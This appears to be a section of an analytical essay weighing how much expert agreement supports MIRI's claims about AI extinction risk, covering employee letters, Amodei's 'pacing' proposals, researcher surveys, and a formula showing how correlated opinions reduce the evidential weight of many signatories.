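In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the same phrase in September for his own proposal, and Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes him as saying that capabilities should grow slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up". A call for pacing supports the first half of claim 5, because an adequate plan would not need extra time. It is stronger evidence when it comes from employees, who may lose money by it. But pacing is worthwhile only if the extra time is likely to help, and it is a far weaker remedy than a ban lasting decades.

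Amodei came closest to MIRI's remedy when he wrote that AI which builds the next generation of AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". That would rule out one dangerous kind of research and leave the rest of the industry running.

The third document is a paper of September 2026 by Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. According to Exame's report, "Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study", tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that last months. If so, the companies are closer to the goal described in claim 1 than most people assume. Claim 4 would also be more worrying, because developers would have less time to study each model before the next one arrived. Neither point makes extinction nearly certain. A full halt would end the main work of the companies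 where Pachocki and Clark hold senior positions.

Individual estimates show the same pattern. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, mostly academics, and over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Noahpinion puts the median answer at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and the average at 15 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo, at about 80 per cent, is one of the few prominent people outside MIRI who come near its figure. Noahpinion also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders is drafting a bill to ban superintelligence. That is political support for the halt MIRI proposes, but Sanders isn't an expert on claims 2 to 4.

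### How much of the agreement comes from MIRI

People who learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky add little evidence that he is right, and there are more of them than the list of signatories suggests. Amodei is an important example. To show that Amodei feared AI before his company existed, Alexander cites a 62-page record of a conversation about MIRI's strategy on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei and Yudkowsky both took part. The record is good evidence against a corporate plot, but it also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky before entering the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he dates his move into AI to 2014 and says he came to see its serious risks after that.

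Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has an even closer connection to MIRI, because he used to work there. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how, in September 2026, he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Hinton called this "not unreasonable".

Critics of the whole community have made the same observation more harshly. Steven Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), complained that people who fear AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the Rationalist and effective altruist movements. Yudkowsky founded the Rationalist movement, which tries to help people reason better. Singal reports a similar argument from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks AI leaders' apocalyptic talk reflects how Rationalists have always discussed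 AI and doesn't mean those leaders have seen evidence that others haven't.

Shared origins can greatly reduce what a long list of names is worth. Suppose n people each estimate the risk, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. Their average is then about as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With 1,100 people and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 10. A hundred people with the same correlation would be worth about 9, so the other thousand add almost nothing. If the correlation were 0.5, all 1,100 would be worth two. Nobody has measured the correlation among employees of AI companies, but they read the same essays and talk to one another at work, so it is unlikely to be close to zero. The same applies to sceptics. Pinker, Marcus and two of their allies were all on the same email exchanges in 2022.

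A person can learn an argument from someone else and still judge it for himself. Amodei was one of the advisers Open Philanthropy consulted for its harsh 2016 review of MIRI's research, so he was able to reject what MIRI told him. Suppose he would accept an argument of Yudkowsky's 80 per cent of the time if it was sound and 40 per cent of the time if it was flawed. His acceptance should then double the odds that it is sound. That is weaker evidence than if he had discovered the argument independently, but stronger than a disciple's agreement.

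He also had his own reasons for raising the alarm in 2026. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and a sharp acceleration in progress since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. Other people can check both, and neither depends on anything Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. Newport's argument is weaker against a warning that comes with such evidence than against one that only repeats old fears.

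The researchers in the 2024 survey probably formed their views most independently of MIRI, along with Hinton and Bengio, who spent decades on neural networks before warning about AI. Even they have been exposed to years of public argument that MIRI helped to start. But their risk estimates are much lower than MIRI's, which would be surprising if they were repeating its views.

A reader could therefore ignore everything MIRI has said and still have good reason to take the risk of extinction seriously and to doubt that the companies' present plans are adequate. MIRI's record matters much more for the claim that extinction is nearly certain, because very few others hold that view, and some of the people who come closest to it learned the subject from MIRI.
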